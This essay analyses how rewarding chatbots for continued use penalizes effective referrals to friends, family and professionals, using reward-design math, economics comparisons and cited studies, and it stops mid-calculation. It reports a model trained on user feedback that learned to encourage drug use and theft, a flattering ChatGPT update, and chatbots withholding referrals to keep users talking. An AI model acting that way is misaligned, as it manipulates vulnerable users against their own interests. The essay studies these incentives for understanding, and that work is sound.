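# Why rewarding continued chatbot use penalizes referring users to friends, family and professionals

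## How chatbots are rewarded, and the claim about referrals

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour from rewards, which are numerical scores that developers assign to replies. A woman might write to a chatbot every night about her failing marriage. The chatbot can keep talking with her, or it can suggest that she call her sister or see a counsellor. If developers reward continued use, a reply that succeeds in sending her to someone else scores lower than one that keeps her writing. Training on that reward then makes effective referrals less likely.

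Her case is fairly ordinary. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in April 2026 that 12% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance were about relationships. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, a summary of the same study, puts personal guidance at about 6% of one million conversations. Roughly seven in every thousand conversations were therefore requests for guidance about a relationship, which people would normally take to a therapist, mentor, friend or relative.

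### How training changes a chatbot

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model simply continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training that follows, gives the example of a pretrained model that continues a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

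Developers then adjust the model in stages. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers to teach it to answer questions. They collect judgements about which replies are better and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict a score for a reply. Next, in reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes several replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Lambert notes that developers commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which limits how much the reward can change the chatbot.

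Developers need a reward model because nobody can write down a formula for a good reply. The usual training material is a set of comparisons: a person chooses between two replies, and training adjusts the reward model until the chosen reply scores above the other. But a reward model can also learn from events. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe one built at Chai Research, which runs a companion app, a product whose chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Their model estimates a probability:

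R(reply) = P(the reply is engaging, given the conversation so far)

In the simplest version, the training label marked a reply as "engaging" if the user sent another message. This is a continuation label. It reflects whether the reply helped the user only to the extent that this affects whether they write back.

Developers can use a reward model without changing the chatbot's weights. They can have the chatbot draft N replies, score each one, and show the user only the highest-scoring reply. Irvine and colleagues used this method, called best-of-N sampling, as a quick step toward reinforcement learning, with N set to four in their first experiments. Suppose the chatbot drafts four replies to the woman with the failing marriage, three that ask about her evening and one that suggests talking to her sister. If the reward model predicts that the suggestion is the most likely to end the conversation,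 she never sees it. The chatbot still drafts the suggestion as often as before, so it would reappear if the developer removed the filter, whereas a weight update makes the chatbot draft it less often. The user may not notice any difference between the two methods, but a researcher who tests the model without the filter will get different results.

Filtering is not always the gentler option, because it can select replies that exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, warns that such replies become easier to find as N, the number of candidate replies, grows.

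### Who or what supplies the score

Chatbot rewards come from paid raters, users' explicit reactions, or users' behaviour. Paid raters compare replies using a developer's guidelines, either by reading logged conversations or by chatting with the model themselves. Explicit reactions include thumbs-up buttons, star ratings and emoji. Behaviour covers actions that users don't intend as ratings, such as sending another message, regenerating a reply, closing the tab or coming back the next day.

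Companies have reasons to rely less on paid raters and more on feedback from users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that this feedback costs the provider nothing, suits its commercial interests and could make the product more personal. Irvine and colleagues add that raters can find it hard to judge how engaging a reply is, whereas a log of the conversation records whether the user stayed.

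The sources can score the same reply differently. The woman might give a thumbs-up to the advice to call her sister, then close the app and call, so the reply gets a positive reaction but a continuation label of zero. A paid rater's score would depend on the guidelines, which may also favor engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and ranked them by how engaging they were. A preference for engagement can therefore get into the reward without any usage data.

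Most developers probably combine several sources of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT with reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and attributes the final behaviour to which signals are used and how they are weighted. So a company that rewards continued use may still produce a chatbot that readily refers people elsewhere, if signals that favour referral carry more weight.

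### Where usage enters

Developers can use usage data as the training label, to choose training data, or to choose which model to release. The Meta characters are an example of all three.

Nie and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. They had candidate models generate several replies to each of a set of prompts from real traffic, scored the replies partly on predicted continuation and predicted thumbs-up, and kept the best reply to each prompt if it cleared a threshold. They then fine-tuned the chatbot on the replies they had kept. The team chose not to use either prediction directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, because it found such signals too easy to exploit with replies that raise the score without being better. The continuation label therefore affected the chatbot's weights only through the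 choice of training examples, which is a weaker influence than direct optimization.

Release decisions are based on A/B tests, live experiments in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions of a product. In Meta's tests, for instance, about a tenth of traffic went to the new model and another tenth to the current one for a week, and then the team compared how much each group used the characters. Choosing which trained version to release, often based on such comparisons, is called model selection.

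Model selection changes no weights, but it favours some behaviours over others, and the effect can add up over many rounds. Meta went through 15 versions and used fresh traffic from the deployed models to train their successors. A developer can also select for usage without ever training on it. OpenAI's small-scale A/B tests of ChatGPT, for example, measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

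Irvine and colleagues first tracked conversation length for about twelve hours. They then ran a 30-day test of whether users came back, but only for systems that beat the previous best on length. They would therefore have dropped a system that shortened conversations before finding out whether it brought more people back a month later.

### How much, how often and how far ahead

"Continued use" covers two quantities that can change independently, conversation volume and retention. Conversation volume is how much a user talks to the chatbot, counted in messages, turns or minutes, such as the forty messages the woman sends on Tuesday night. Retention is whether a user comes back after a set time, as when she opens the app again on Wednesday or thirty days later. Irvine and colleagues measure volume as the average number of user messages per session, and "day 30 retention" as the share of users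 who are active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. Nie and colleagues make a related distinction between breadth, which is whether a user engaged at all, averaged over the test week, and depth, which is the amount of engagement among those who did.

If the woman starts seeing a counsellor, her long nights with the chatbot may stop while she still checks in every Sunday. Her total use would then fall sharply, but her weekly retention would stay perfect. OpenAI made much the same distinction in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), saying that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks but does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. This does not establish whether return visits feed into training, or how heavily they count when the company chooses a model.

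Retention brings in the question of time. The horizon is how far into the future the consequences of a reply count toward its reward. If only the woman's next message counts, the horizon closes within minutes; if her presence a month from now counts, it takes in everything that happens after she calls her sister. In its general form, reinforcement learning adds up rewards over many steps, with each later reward shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

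total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With one step per day and γ = 0.9, a visit thirty days away is worth about 4% of a visit today. Designers of recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos people see next, already express retention as a discounted reward. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) sets the reward at 1 if the user returns and is active within a given window after a recommendation and 0 otherwise, and discounts later rewards.

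Chatbot training is usually simpler. Lambert describes the standard set-up as a single step, in which the model gets one prompt, writes one reply and receives one score, with no discounting because nothing follows. Nie and colleagues also worked this way, holding the conversation so far fixed and optimizing only the last reply. Such training can still account for later events if the label depends on them. A score built on Meta's ten-minute label has a ten-minute horizon, even though the training treats each reply as a separate event.

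Credit assignment means attributing a later outcome to the earlier reply that helped cause it. If the woman stops writing on Thursday, the cause may have been Thursday's reply, Monday's suggestion that she call her sister, or nothing the chatbot wrote. Training needs some rule for this, and the rule can be crude. Irvine and colleagues labeled a reply good if the user sent at least K more messages after it. Suppose the chatbot suggests calling the sister, the woman thanks it, the chatbot wishes her luck, and she leaves. With K = 1, the suggestion gets a good label because she answered it, and the good wishes get a bad one. With K = 2, both get a bad label, even though the woman did the same thing.

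### Suggesting a person and reaching one

A referral is a chatbot's suggestion that the user turn to another person, such as a friend, relative, doctor or therapist. A handoff is a referral that the user acts on, and the claim at the start was about handoffs. A reward based on usage depends on what the user does next, so if the woman reads the suggestion, ignores it and keeps typing, the referral isn't penalized and gets a good continuation label, like any other reply she answers.

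A handoff does not always reduce the reward. A user may call her sister and then come back to tell the chatbot about the call. The reward falls only with displacement, when she uses the chatbot less because she now gets the help from another person. The size of the penalty therefore depends on how often referrals become handoffs and how often handoffs displace use, and the formal argument has to treat these steps separately. Even under strong pressure to increase use, a chatbot could keep mentioning professionals in nearly every sensitive conversation if few users acted on the advice, and a count of referrals alone would not show how few did.

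The incentive comes from the training procedure and does not require intent. Sampling is random, so a chatbot produces different replies to the same prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more common. The chatbot does not need to want company or know what the score measures, and the developers do not need to want users isolated. Irvine and colleagues chose their labels on the assumption that people who enjoy a conversation will stay in it longer.

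Williams and colleagues saw this happen with other behaviour. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their scenarios, and trained it on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. The method found higher-scoring replies only by random sampling. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging simulated users who wanted to take drugs or commit theft, because those users rated encouragement highly. Since the experiment used simulated users and did not measure referrals, it supports the mechanism but does not establish that any released chatbot has learned to withhold referrals.

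## The argument step by step, and when it fails

Suppose a developer rewards the chatbot for how much the woman with the failing marriage uses it. Call her use today u₀, her use tomorrow u₁, and so on, in messages, minutes or active days. With the same discounting as before, the total reward after a reply is

V = u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …

where each u is an average over the things she might do.

The chatbot can reply in a way that keeps her talking, and the use that follows is then worth S (for "stay"). Or it can suggest that she call her sister. She takes up the suggestion with probability p, and her later use is then worth H (for "handoff"). If she ignores it, assume for now that she carries on as if the chatbot had never made it, so that her use is still worth S. On average the referral yields (1 − p)S + pH. Subtracting that from S gives the cost of the referral:

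C = p × (S − H)

The cost is the chance that she takes up the referral times the use lost afterwards.

The penalty for a referral is proportional to p, the probability that the user acts on it, so the reward penalizes more effective referrals more heavily. A closing line about professional help, which perhaps one user in fifty acts on, lowers the expected reward very little. A reply that helps a user write a text message to her sister, and that 40% of users act on, lowers it twenty times as much.

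### Four conditions for a penalty

C is a loss of use, and a loss of use changes the chatbot only if training or a release decision responds to it. Suppose the chatbot refers with probability r in conversations like hers, and a single number θ inside the model controls r (through the logistic function, so that r rises from 0 to 1 as θ increases). The average reward is then S − rC. Reinforcement learning adjusts θ in whichever direction raises that average, and the slope is

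−r(1 − r) × C

Real training usually works with less than the full C. Let m be the share of the lost use that the reward counts, and k the share of the counted loss that the training procedure attributes to the referring reply. The push on θ becomes

−r(1 − r) × k × m × p × (S − H)

If any factor is zero, there is no push. Provided that at least some users act on referrals, a penalty therefore needs four things:

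- The handoff displaces use, so that S is greater than H.
- The reward counts the lost use.
- Credit for the loss reaches the referring reply.
- Training or selection sees replies that differ in how often they refer.

Whether displacement occurs depends on how users behave, so the choice of algorithm can't determine it. Studies of users can measure S − H, which may be zero or even negative.

Whether the reward counts the loss of chatbot use after a referral depends on what it measures and for how long. A reward for daily visits doesn't count a drop in messages if the user still visits every day, and a label that covers only ten minutes doesn't count any later drop.

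A drop in use is harder to attribute to a referral when it comes weeks later. If the developer spreads the penalty for the drop over every reply from the past month, the referral gets only a small part of it. Across many thousands of users, replies that refer people elsewhere would still come before a drop more often than other replies, but the developer would need far more data to detect this.

Training can also penalize referrals that don't reduce use. Chatbots mostly refer people who are in trouble, and people in trouble may stop using an app for other reasons. A reward model trained on old logs could then associate referrals with users leaving and score them lower. Comparing several replies to the same conversation avoids this error, provided the scores don't come from such logs.

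The last condition corresponds to r(1 − r), which is 0.25 for a chatbot that refers half the time and about 0.01 for one that refers 99% of the time. If safety training makes a chatbot refer users in nearly every sensitive conversation, the algorithm has almost no non-referrals to compare with the referrals, so the chatbot can keep referring users even though the reward disfavours it. This protection may not last, since safety training did not hold for long in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

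Meeting all four conditions creates an incentive, but the system may not learn the behaviour. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) says an incentive for a behaviour exists when the behaviour raises the reward the system receives in training. The paper traces incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from a system's decision through the things it affects to its reward. In the woman's case, the reply leads to the call, the call leads to less writing, and less writing lowers the score. Carroll and colleagues stress that a system may never act on an incentive, because it had too little data or training, lacked the capacity, or settled on a behaviour that small changes don't improve.

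### Thirty days of one user

Some invented numbers show how large the cost could be and what would reverse it. Count active days over 30 days, with no discounting. A user who is active on 80% of days gives 24 active days. After a handoff the same user is active on 50% of days, which gives 15. If 40% of users take up the referral, the expected total is

0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 15 = 20.4

so the referral costs 3.6 active days, or 15% of the total.

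This sum treats the user who keeps talking to the chatbot as certain to stay all month. Some won't. Perhaps the conversations go in circles and the user gives up. Let users who are not referred quit at day 10 with probability q, which leaves 8 active days. Keeping them then yields

24(1 − q) + 8q = 24 − 16q

and the referral wins once this falls below 20.4, which happens when q exceeds 22.5%. Below that rate a reward for active days penalizes the referral, and above it the same reward favours it. The sign of the effect depends on facts about users that the developer may not know.

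The 22.5% figure favors referral, however, because it assumes that every referred user stays for the whole month, including the 60% who ignored the suggestion. If that 60% quit at the same rate as users whom the chatbot never referred, referral yields 20.4 − 9.6q, and q has to exceed 56.25% before referring yields more than not referring. The two break-even points differ because the first assumes that a suggestion does some good even for users who ignore it, perhaps by making the chatbot seem honest about its limits.

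Timing also matters, because in the example displacement begins at once while quitting begins on day 10. With the original assumptions and a daily discount factor of 0.9, later days count for less, and the break-even rate rises from 22.5% to about 47%. If the reward stops counting after ten days, no value of q is enough for referral to break even, because a user who is about to quit has the same 8 active days as one who will stay, while referral yields 6.8. The reward therefore penalizes referral most when its horizon includes the displacement but not the quitting.

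### Trust, decline and ignored advice

Trust is one reason to expect S − H to be small, since a user who got good advice about a counsellor has reason to come back with the next problem. In the example, trust would have to add 12 percentage points to the activity of every referred user, whether or not they acted on the advice, to cancel the 3.6 days. If trust affected only those who acted on it, they would have to stay as active as before, with no displacement at all. One good suggestion seems unlikely to have an effect that large within a month, but trust may take longer to increase use. The woman might return after half a year with a question about her job, which a 30-day reward would not count. Her sister might also start using the chatbot, but a reward computed separately for each user would leave that out.

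Chatbots and people might also meet different needs, as Sotala (2023), who disclosed a job at a company that makes coaching chatbots, argues in *In Defense of Chatbot Romance*. Sotala notes that people discuss the same subject with a therapist and with friends, and that few stop dating because they have a pet. If a chatbot is like a pet in this respect, the woman's calls to her sister don't reduce her chatbot use. But Sotala also compares emotional needs to hunger, which people can forget for a while after eating, to argue that support from a chatbot makes people more patient with other humans. The same comparison implies that a long talk with her sister could displace chatbot use, because the woman may not feel like writing to the chatbot that night.

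Another objection is that users who get worse will leave, so a reward for use already punishes a chatbot that keeps people it cannot help. Some users do leave this way, which the example represents with q. Sotala quotes one user, lonely in a new city, who discovered ChatGPT, talked to it late into the night, and deleted it about three weeks later after sensing that something was off. But until then the distress had produced long conversations. If people quit only after 20 days, the break-even rate in the example doubles to 45%, because a later exit loses fewer days of use. Users who get better may leave too. A commenter on Sotala's essay recalled having an imaginary companion during a terrible year at college and outgrowing him within months once life improved.

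Users may ignore most referrals. If only 5% of users act on one, the loss in the example falls to 0.45 active days, a difference that noise in training could easily hide. This is a good reason to doubt that rewarding use would eliminate referrals. But it could still lower their quality, because the reward is still higher for a perfunctory mention of therapy than for an offer to help find a therapist nearby.

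The loss is smaller still when a company compares two versions of a general assistant. Suppose one user in twenty brings a problem like the woman's in a given month, and one version refers 10% of those users while the other refers 30%. At 3.6 days lost per referral, the second version averages 0.036 fewer active days per user that month, or about 0.15% of the total. Almost any other difference between the versions, such as speed, would hide a loss that small. On a companion app where half the users bring such problems, the loss is ten times as large, and a big enough test could detect it.

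### Whether competition rewards good referrals

A company might still profit from good referrals if users prefer products that do them good. Commenters on *In Defense of Chatbot Romance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, debated this at length. Sotala suggested that companion chatbots might come to encourage users to look for human partners as well. A commenter thought this expected too much of companies, since Facebook doesn't suggest a break to people who use it unhealthily.

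Sotala replied that helping people do things outside the chat had been a large part of ChatGPT from the beginning, and that even Character.ai, a site for talking to fictional characters, offered bots for practising job interviews and planning trips. Sotala also argued that people mostly know what is bad for them and would leave a manipulative chatbot for a more wholesome competitor. People can also use a product heavily because it is useful, as they do with Google Drive.

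The commenter asked which chatbots companies have an economic incentive to make. The commenter argued that years of public anger had not driven most users off Facebook, that lotteries had survived similar criticism, and that the people drawn to chatbots would on average already be in a worse psychological state. Sotala answered that people stay on Facebook because their friends are there. A chatbot is about as useful to someone whether or not anyone else uses it, so leaving it is more like switching to another computer game than leaving Facebook.

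Nobody in the exchange had data on chatbot users, and much of the argument is by analogy. In terms of the example, the disagreement is that Sotala expects badly served users to quit and the commenter expects them to stay. Easy switching raises q only among users who feel badly served, and a lonely person who enjoys talking to the chatbot every night may not feel that way.

In 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, made it flatter its users extravagantly, and thousands of people praised it. In a later comment on *In Defense of Chatbot Romance*, Sotala became somewhat more pessimistic because of this. Sotala still thought Facebook was the wrong comparison, because people resented Facebook while using it, but worried that a surprisingly large number of people might sincerely believe a flattering chatbot was good for them. If so, they would freely choose it over a competitor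 that sent them to their friends.

With a subscription, the user who drops from 24 active days to 15 pays the same monthly price and costs less to serve, so a referral can lower the training reward without lowering revenue. But people who use the chatbot less are presumably more likely to cancel, and a company that expects this still has a reason to reward use.

### Doctors who earn more by keeping patients

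General practitioners have faced a version of this problem for much longer, and researchers have measured what they do. Godager, Iversen and Ma (2015), in *Competition, gatekeeping, and health care access*, model a doctor who earns a fee for treating a patient, gives up the fee by referring the patient to a specialist, and cares to some degree about the patient's benefit either way. Leaving out waiting times and the specialist's right to send the patient back, the doctor refers when

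weight on patient's benefit × (expected benefit from specialist − benefit from doctor) > fee

Doctors refer patients less often when their fee is higher, and more often when they care more about the patient. A chatbot rewarded only for use is like a doctor who gives no weight to the patient's benefit. Even if a counsellor would help the woman much more, referring her increases the chatbot's reward only if some of that benefit leads to further use of the chatbot. Other reward signals, such as one for helpfulness, can give weight to her benefit.

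Godager and colleagues also worked out how competition affects referrals, which bears on Sotala's hope for the market. When patients can easily move to another doctor, each doctor has to pay more attention to what benefits patients, which raises referrals. But each doctor also has fewer patients and more spare time, so treating patients personally becomes more attractive, which lowers referrals. The researchers then studied about 6,400 people in a Norwegian survey from 2008 and 2009, using measures of competition such as the number of local practices open to new patients. More competition had either no detectable effect on referrals to specialists or a small positive one.

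That mildly supports the market argument, but Norwegian doctors have an advantage that chatbots lack. Each resident is on one doctor's list, the doctor receives a yearly sum for each listed patient, and patients need a referral to see most specialists. A patient sent to a specialist therefore stays on the list and has to come back for the next referral. The woman doesn't have to return to the chatbot after she finds a counsellor.

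The form of payment seems to matter more than competition. In October 1987 general practitioners in the city of Copenhagen, who had received only a flat sum for each listed patient, began to earn fees for individual services too. Krasnik, Groenewegen and colleagues (1990), in *Changing remuneration systems*, collected records from 71 of them before and after the change. By November 1988, referrals to specialists had fallen to 77% of their earlier rate and referrals to hospitals to 68%, while treatments that now earned an extra fee had nearly doubled. A Norwegian trial changed pay in the opposite direction, so that doctors earned more for each listed patient and a smaller part of their income from fees. Iversen and Lurås (2000), in *The effect of capitation on GPs' referral decisions*, predicted that referrals would rise, and an exploratory study of participating doctors supported the prediction.

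Paying doctors a fee per service resembles rewarding a chatbot for conversation volume, and paying them per listed patient resembles rewarding it for retention. If the comparison holds, rewarding volume should discourage referral more than rewarding retention does. The comparison is inexact because ethics and professional standards also shape what doctors do, as *International developments in revenues and incomes of general practitioners* points out. A chatbot has only the ethics and standards that its developers train into it.

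Fewer referrals did not mean worse care in Copenhagen. *Starve the Doctor* (Jensen, 2009) compared firstborn children in the city and the surrounding county across the years of the reform. Babies whose mothers had seen doctors on the flat payment weighed 1.5% less at birth and were 39% more likely to be born preterm than those whose mothers had seen doctors who also earned fees. The effect came mainly from mothers under 27, who may have needed the extra attention most. The comparison does not isolate the effect of referrals, since the reform also led doctors to examine and treat more, but it is a reason not to treat every lost referral as a harm. A chatbot that keeps a user and helps her well may serve her better than one that quickly refers her elsewhere, although the Copenhagen doctors earned their fees for examinations and treatments, not for the length of the conversation.

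### Paying for referrals

Some professions pay people for referring cases. In *Referrals*, Garicano and Santos (2004) study an expert who diagnoses a case, alone knows its value, and can either take it on or pass it to someone more skilled. Their opening example is an injury lawyer with little trial experience. If he earns only from the cases he works on, he keeps some that a better lawyer should have.

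A flat referral fee doesn't solve the problem. The lawyer will refer any case that is worth less to him than the fee, so a fee high enough to make him refer the valuable cases makes him refer the trivial ones too. A flat fee does work when the more skilled expert refers cases to the less skilled one, because the more skilled expert wants to get rid of the trivial cases anyway.

Experts do not need a fee to refer work they could not have done themselves. Law firms in international networks usually pass clients to one another without charging, for instance when a client needs to register a trademark abroad. Similarly, rewards for use should do little to stop a chatbot from recommending a dentist, since it cannot fill a tooth and loses little conversation by recommending someone who can. But when a user is dealing with grief, loneliness or a failing marriage, the chatbot can provide part of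 what a friend or therapist would, so it has more conversation to lose by referring them.

A developer could add a fixed bonus whenever the chatbot refers someone. In the 30-day example, the bonus would have to be worth more than 3.6 active days. For a heavier user, who is active on 90% of days and would be active on 30% after accepting a referral, the expected loss at the same 40% take-up is 7.2 days. A bonus worth 4 days would therefore be enough for the chatbot to refer the first user but not the heavier one, who may well depend on it more. A bonus worth 8 days would cover both, but it would also reward the chatbot for suggesting a therapist to people who don't need one, such as someone asking for a recipe.

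Experts can instead share the income from the case. In New York, a lawyer who refers an injury claim can receive part of what the other lawyer earns from it, so he gets more for passing on a better case. But the lawyer who does the work keeps only part of the income and has less reason to work hard. Garicano and Santos show that when a case is valuable enough, this loss of effort is so large that the first expert keeps the case instead of referring it. Partnerships, in which experts agree in advance on who takes which cases and how to divide the income, handle valuable cases better but weaken effort elsewhere.

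The accounting firm Andersen first shared too much income between its auditors and consultants, then too little. Its auditors often came across consulting work while checking a client's books. At first the two groups shared all income equally, so the auditors readily referred the work, but the consultants had little reason to work hard and earned less than they could elsewhere. In 1988 the two sides separated their incomes, and the more profitable side, consulting, agreed to transfer 15% to auditing. An auditor could now keep all the income from a consulting job by doing it, or 15% by referring it. Auditors began to keep the jobs, and in 1998 the consultants asked for arbitration to split the firm.

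For a chatbot, the equivalent of a share would be a reward that depends on how things turn out for the woman with her counsellor. Usage logs do not record this, so the developer would have to ask her.

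## Which reward designs penalize referral and which do not

The choice of reward determines two of the four conditions for a penalty: whether the reward counts the use that a handoff displaces, and whether it attributes the loss to the reply that made the referral. The other two depend on whether users talk to the chatbot less after a handoff and whether earlier training left the chatbot referring nearly everyone. The table assumes that handoffs displace some use and that the chatbot refers users in some conversations but not in others. Its last column gives the error that each design can cause in the other direction, usually by favouring unnecessary referrals.

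| Signal | Horizon | Effect on referral | Opposite failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters score one reply | The reply itself | No penalty for lost use; the guidelines decide | Referrals that read well but that nobody acts on |
| Thumbs-up or heart | Usually moments | No penalty for lost use; lower scores if the user feels turned away | Needless goodbyes and offers of outside help |
| Continuation label | The next message or few minutes | Penalizes handoffs that begin at once | Little risk |
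| Session length | One sitting | Penalizes handoffs and every other quick resolution | Little risk |
| Next-day or 30-day return | A day to a month | Penalizes handoffs that keep the user away | Little risk |
| Advertising revenue | One sitting or more | Much like session length | Needless referral to partners who pay a fee |
| Subscription revenue | A billing period | Penalizes handoffs that lead to cancellation | Sending heavy users away to save computing costs |
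| Model selection on any of these | The length of the test | Same direction as the signal, heavily diluted | Same as the signal |
| Delayed judgement by the user | Days or weeks | No penalty if users who left can still answer | Referrals that please users who did not need them |
| Outcome measure | Weeks or months | Favours referrals that help | Referral of people whom the chatbot could have helped |
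| Written rule requiring referral | The reply itself | Favours referral | Stock referrals in ordinary conversations |

### Scores for a single reply

When a paid rater scores the suggestion that the woman call her sister, no one knows yet whether she will. Her later use of the chatbot doesn't affect the score, so m, the share of lost use that the reward counts, is zero. The rater may still prefer a reply that continues the conversation, because the guidelines call for engaging replies, as Meta's did, or because the referral seems dismissive. But the rater can only guess which referrals she would act on, and so has little reason to score those lower than the ones she would ignore.

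Users usually give thumbs-ups and hearts before a referral has had time to replace any of their chatbot use. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's general assistant partly on a reward model that predicts whether a user will put a heart on a reply. Users often gave hearts as a closing gesture, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. In the version with the most weight on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. Rewarding continued conversation would have pushed the chatbot toward fewer goodbyes and more follow-up questions.

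The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to be active a week or two later. A signal can therefore predict retention without penalizing a chatbot for letting users leave.

A reward based on hearts can still penalize a referral if the user takes it as a refusal. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, since people rarely put a heart on a reply that turns them down. A woman who wants to talk about her marriage may react the same way if the chatbot suggests a counsellor instead of answering her. If it answers her first and then suggests the counsellor, she could well react positively.

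### A short horizon is no protection

Developers usually train a chatbot on one reply at a time. This training can still discourage a user's call to her sister, which happens after the reply, whenever the reply's label records a later event.

A continuation label records whether the user wrote back or left after a reply. The developer attaches it to that reply as a number before training starts, so the algorithm can learn from the user's later behaviour without modelling the future.

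Suppose that 80% of users write back within ten minutes of a reply that asks about their evening. Suppose also that 40% of users act on a referral, and that half of those leave at once to make the call, while everyone else behaves as before. The share who write back after a referral is then

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.64

The referral loses 20% of its score, compared with 15% in the 30-day example, so a ten-minute label can penalize a referral as heavily as a label that covers a month.

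If a developer labels each reply with V, the discounted use that followed it, a referral lowers the average label by exactly C. The penalty is the same when the algorithm adds up the rewards itself.

Single-reply training makes it harder for a chatbot to learn a strategy that only works across several replies, such as becoming indispensable in the first week to increase use in the fourth, but withholding a referral takes only one reply. Carroll and colleagues make the related point that a recommender system cannot addict someone in a single step but might over many.

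Pinterest, the image-sharing site, already uses labels like this at scale. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes data on whether users return as sparse, delayed and hard to attribute to any one recommendation. The deployed system therefore pairs each recommended image with what the user did later that day. One label adds up later saves, downloads and screenshots in the session, giving less weight to those further from the recommendation. Ordinary supervised models learn to predict the labels, without reinforcement learning. In live tests, using this label raised the number of sessions with some meaningful action by 0.36% across the site.

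A label measured over a short window misses referrals that take effect later, such as a counselling appointment next week, and those completed within the window, such as a five-minute call after which the user returns to the chat to report on it.

The label is also zero whether she left to call her sister, fell asleep or gave up in disgust. Some developers have instead asked users directly whether they want to continue. In *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, Paranjape, See and colleagues (2020) built a chatbot for Amazon's Alexa speakers and compared three ways of agreeing or disagreeing with users' opinions. The chatbot asked users whether they would like to continue sharing opinions, and a yes counted as a success for the approach. Between 53% and 59% agreed, depending on the approach. A stated wish to continue is better evidence of enjoyment than a stray message, but a user who was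 about to phone a friend would still answer no.

### Volume and retention

A measure of conversation volume penalizes any quick resolution, including those that don't involve other people. Web search has a similar problem. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People who did not find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more advertisements because the advertisements now looked better than the results. Using either measure as the goal would therefore have favored keeping the bug.

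To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the month's queries into three factors:

queries = users × (sessions per user) × (queries per session)

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an A/B test the company decides how many users each group gets, so the number of users cannot serve as a measure of success. The researchers wanted sessions per user to rise, because satisfied people come back. They wanted queries per session to fall, but only if people were finishing what they came to do, since a short session can also mean that the user gave up.

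Sessions per user measures retention and queries per session measures volume, so the bug raised volume by serving people badly. For a chatbot, the equivalent measure of volume is messages per session. Answering a recipe question in one reply instead of five lowers volume but not retention. A long call to a sister does the same if the user returns the next evening. Only a lasting resolution, such as one reached through months of sessions with a counsellor, lowers retention.

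How much a referral lowers retention depends on how the developer measures retention. The user in the 30-day example is active on 80% of days, or 50% after a handoff. Suppose for simplicity that the days are independent. A referral with 40% take-up then lowers the expected chance of activity on the thirtieth day from 80% to 68%, but lowers the chance of activity on at least one day in a given week only from almost 100% to about 99.7%. A weekly measure therefore changes little when a user cuts back, though it fully counts the loss of a user who stops altogether.

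Bing's remedy depends on people always having something else to look up. Someone who finds a plumber quickly will search for something new tomorrow, so better service means more sessions. But the woman talks to the chatbot about her marriage every night. If her sister or a counsellor helps her with it, she may have no reason to come back the next day, and a reward for sessions per user would then penalize a good result. Retention is therefore a doubtful measure when people want help with loneliness or grief, though it is sound for errands.

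For most users the two kinds of measure probably move together, which is why companies treat one as a stand-in for the other. Pinterest's researchers found that people whose sessions lasted more than five minutes came back about 2.2 hours sooner, at the median, than people with shorter sessions, though they caution that this does not establish a cause. Paranjape and colleagues found that users' ratings of their chatbot rose with the number of turns and then fell, perhaps because the chatbot ran out of things to say. A long conversation is some evidence of a good one, up to a point, but that evidence is misleading in some cases, including when the chatbot refers the user to someone else.

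A reward for retention can also favour a slower change that would not show in a single session. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that when a chatbot that is always available and needs nothing in return becomes the main place where someone works through their feelings, it can gradually displace therapy, friendships and other support. If so, thirty-day return rises as the other support declines. The paper presents this displacement as a predictable result of designing for engagement, but what the reward contributes to it in practice is a separate question.

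The time horizon of a revenue reward depends on what customers pay for. Advertising income grows with the number of pages or messages, so it tracks volume, as the jump in Bing's revenue showed. Subscription income falls only when someone cancels, so it is closer to a coarse measure of retention. A company that looked at profit instead might even prefer its heaviest users to write less.

### How model selection dilutes the penalty

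Training on use compares replies to the same kind of conversation, so the whole cost of a referral falls on the reply that made it. Model selection compares averages over everyone, and most people are asking about recipes or spreadsheets. Suppose that 2% of users need a referral in a given month, that one version of the chatbot refers all of them and the other refers none, and that each referral costs 3.6 active days. The versions then differ by

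0.02 × 3.6 = 0.072 active days per user

Users vary a great deal in how often they use a chatbot. If the standard deviation is 10 days, the usual formula for the number of users needed in each group is

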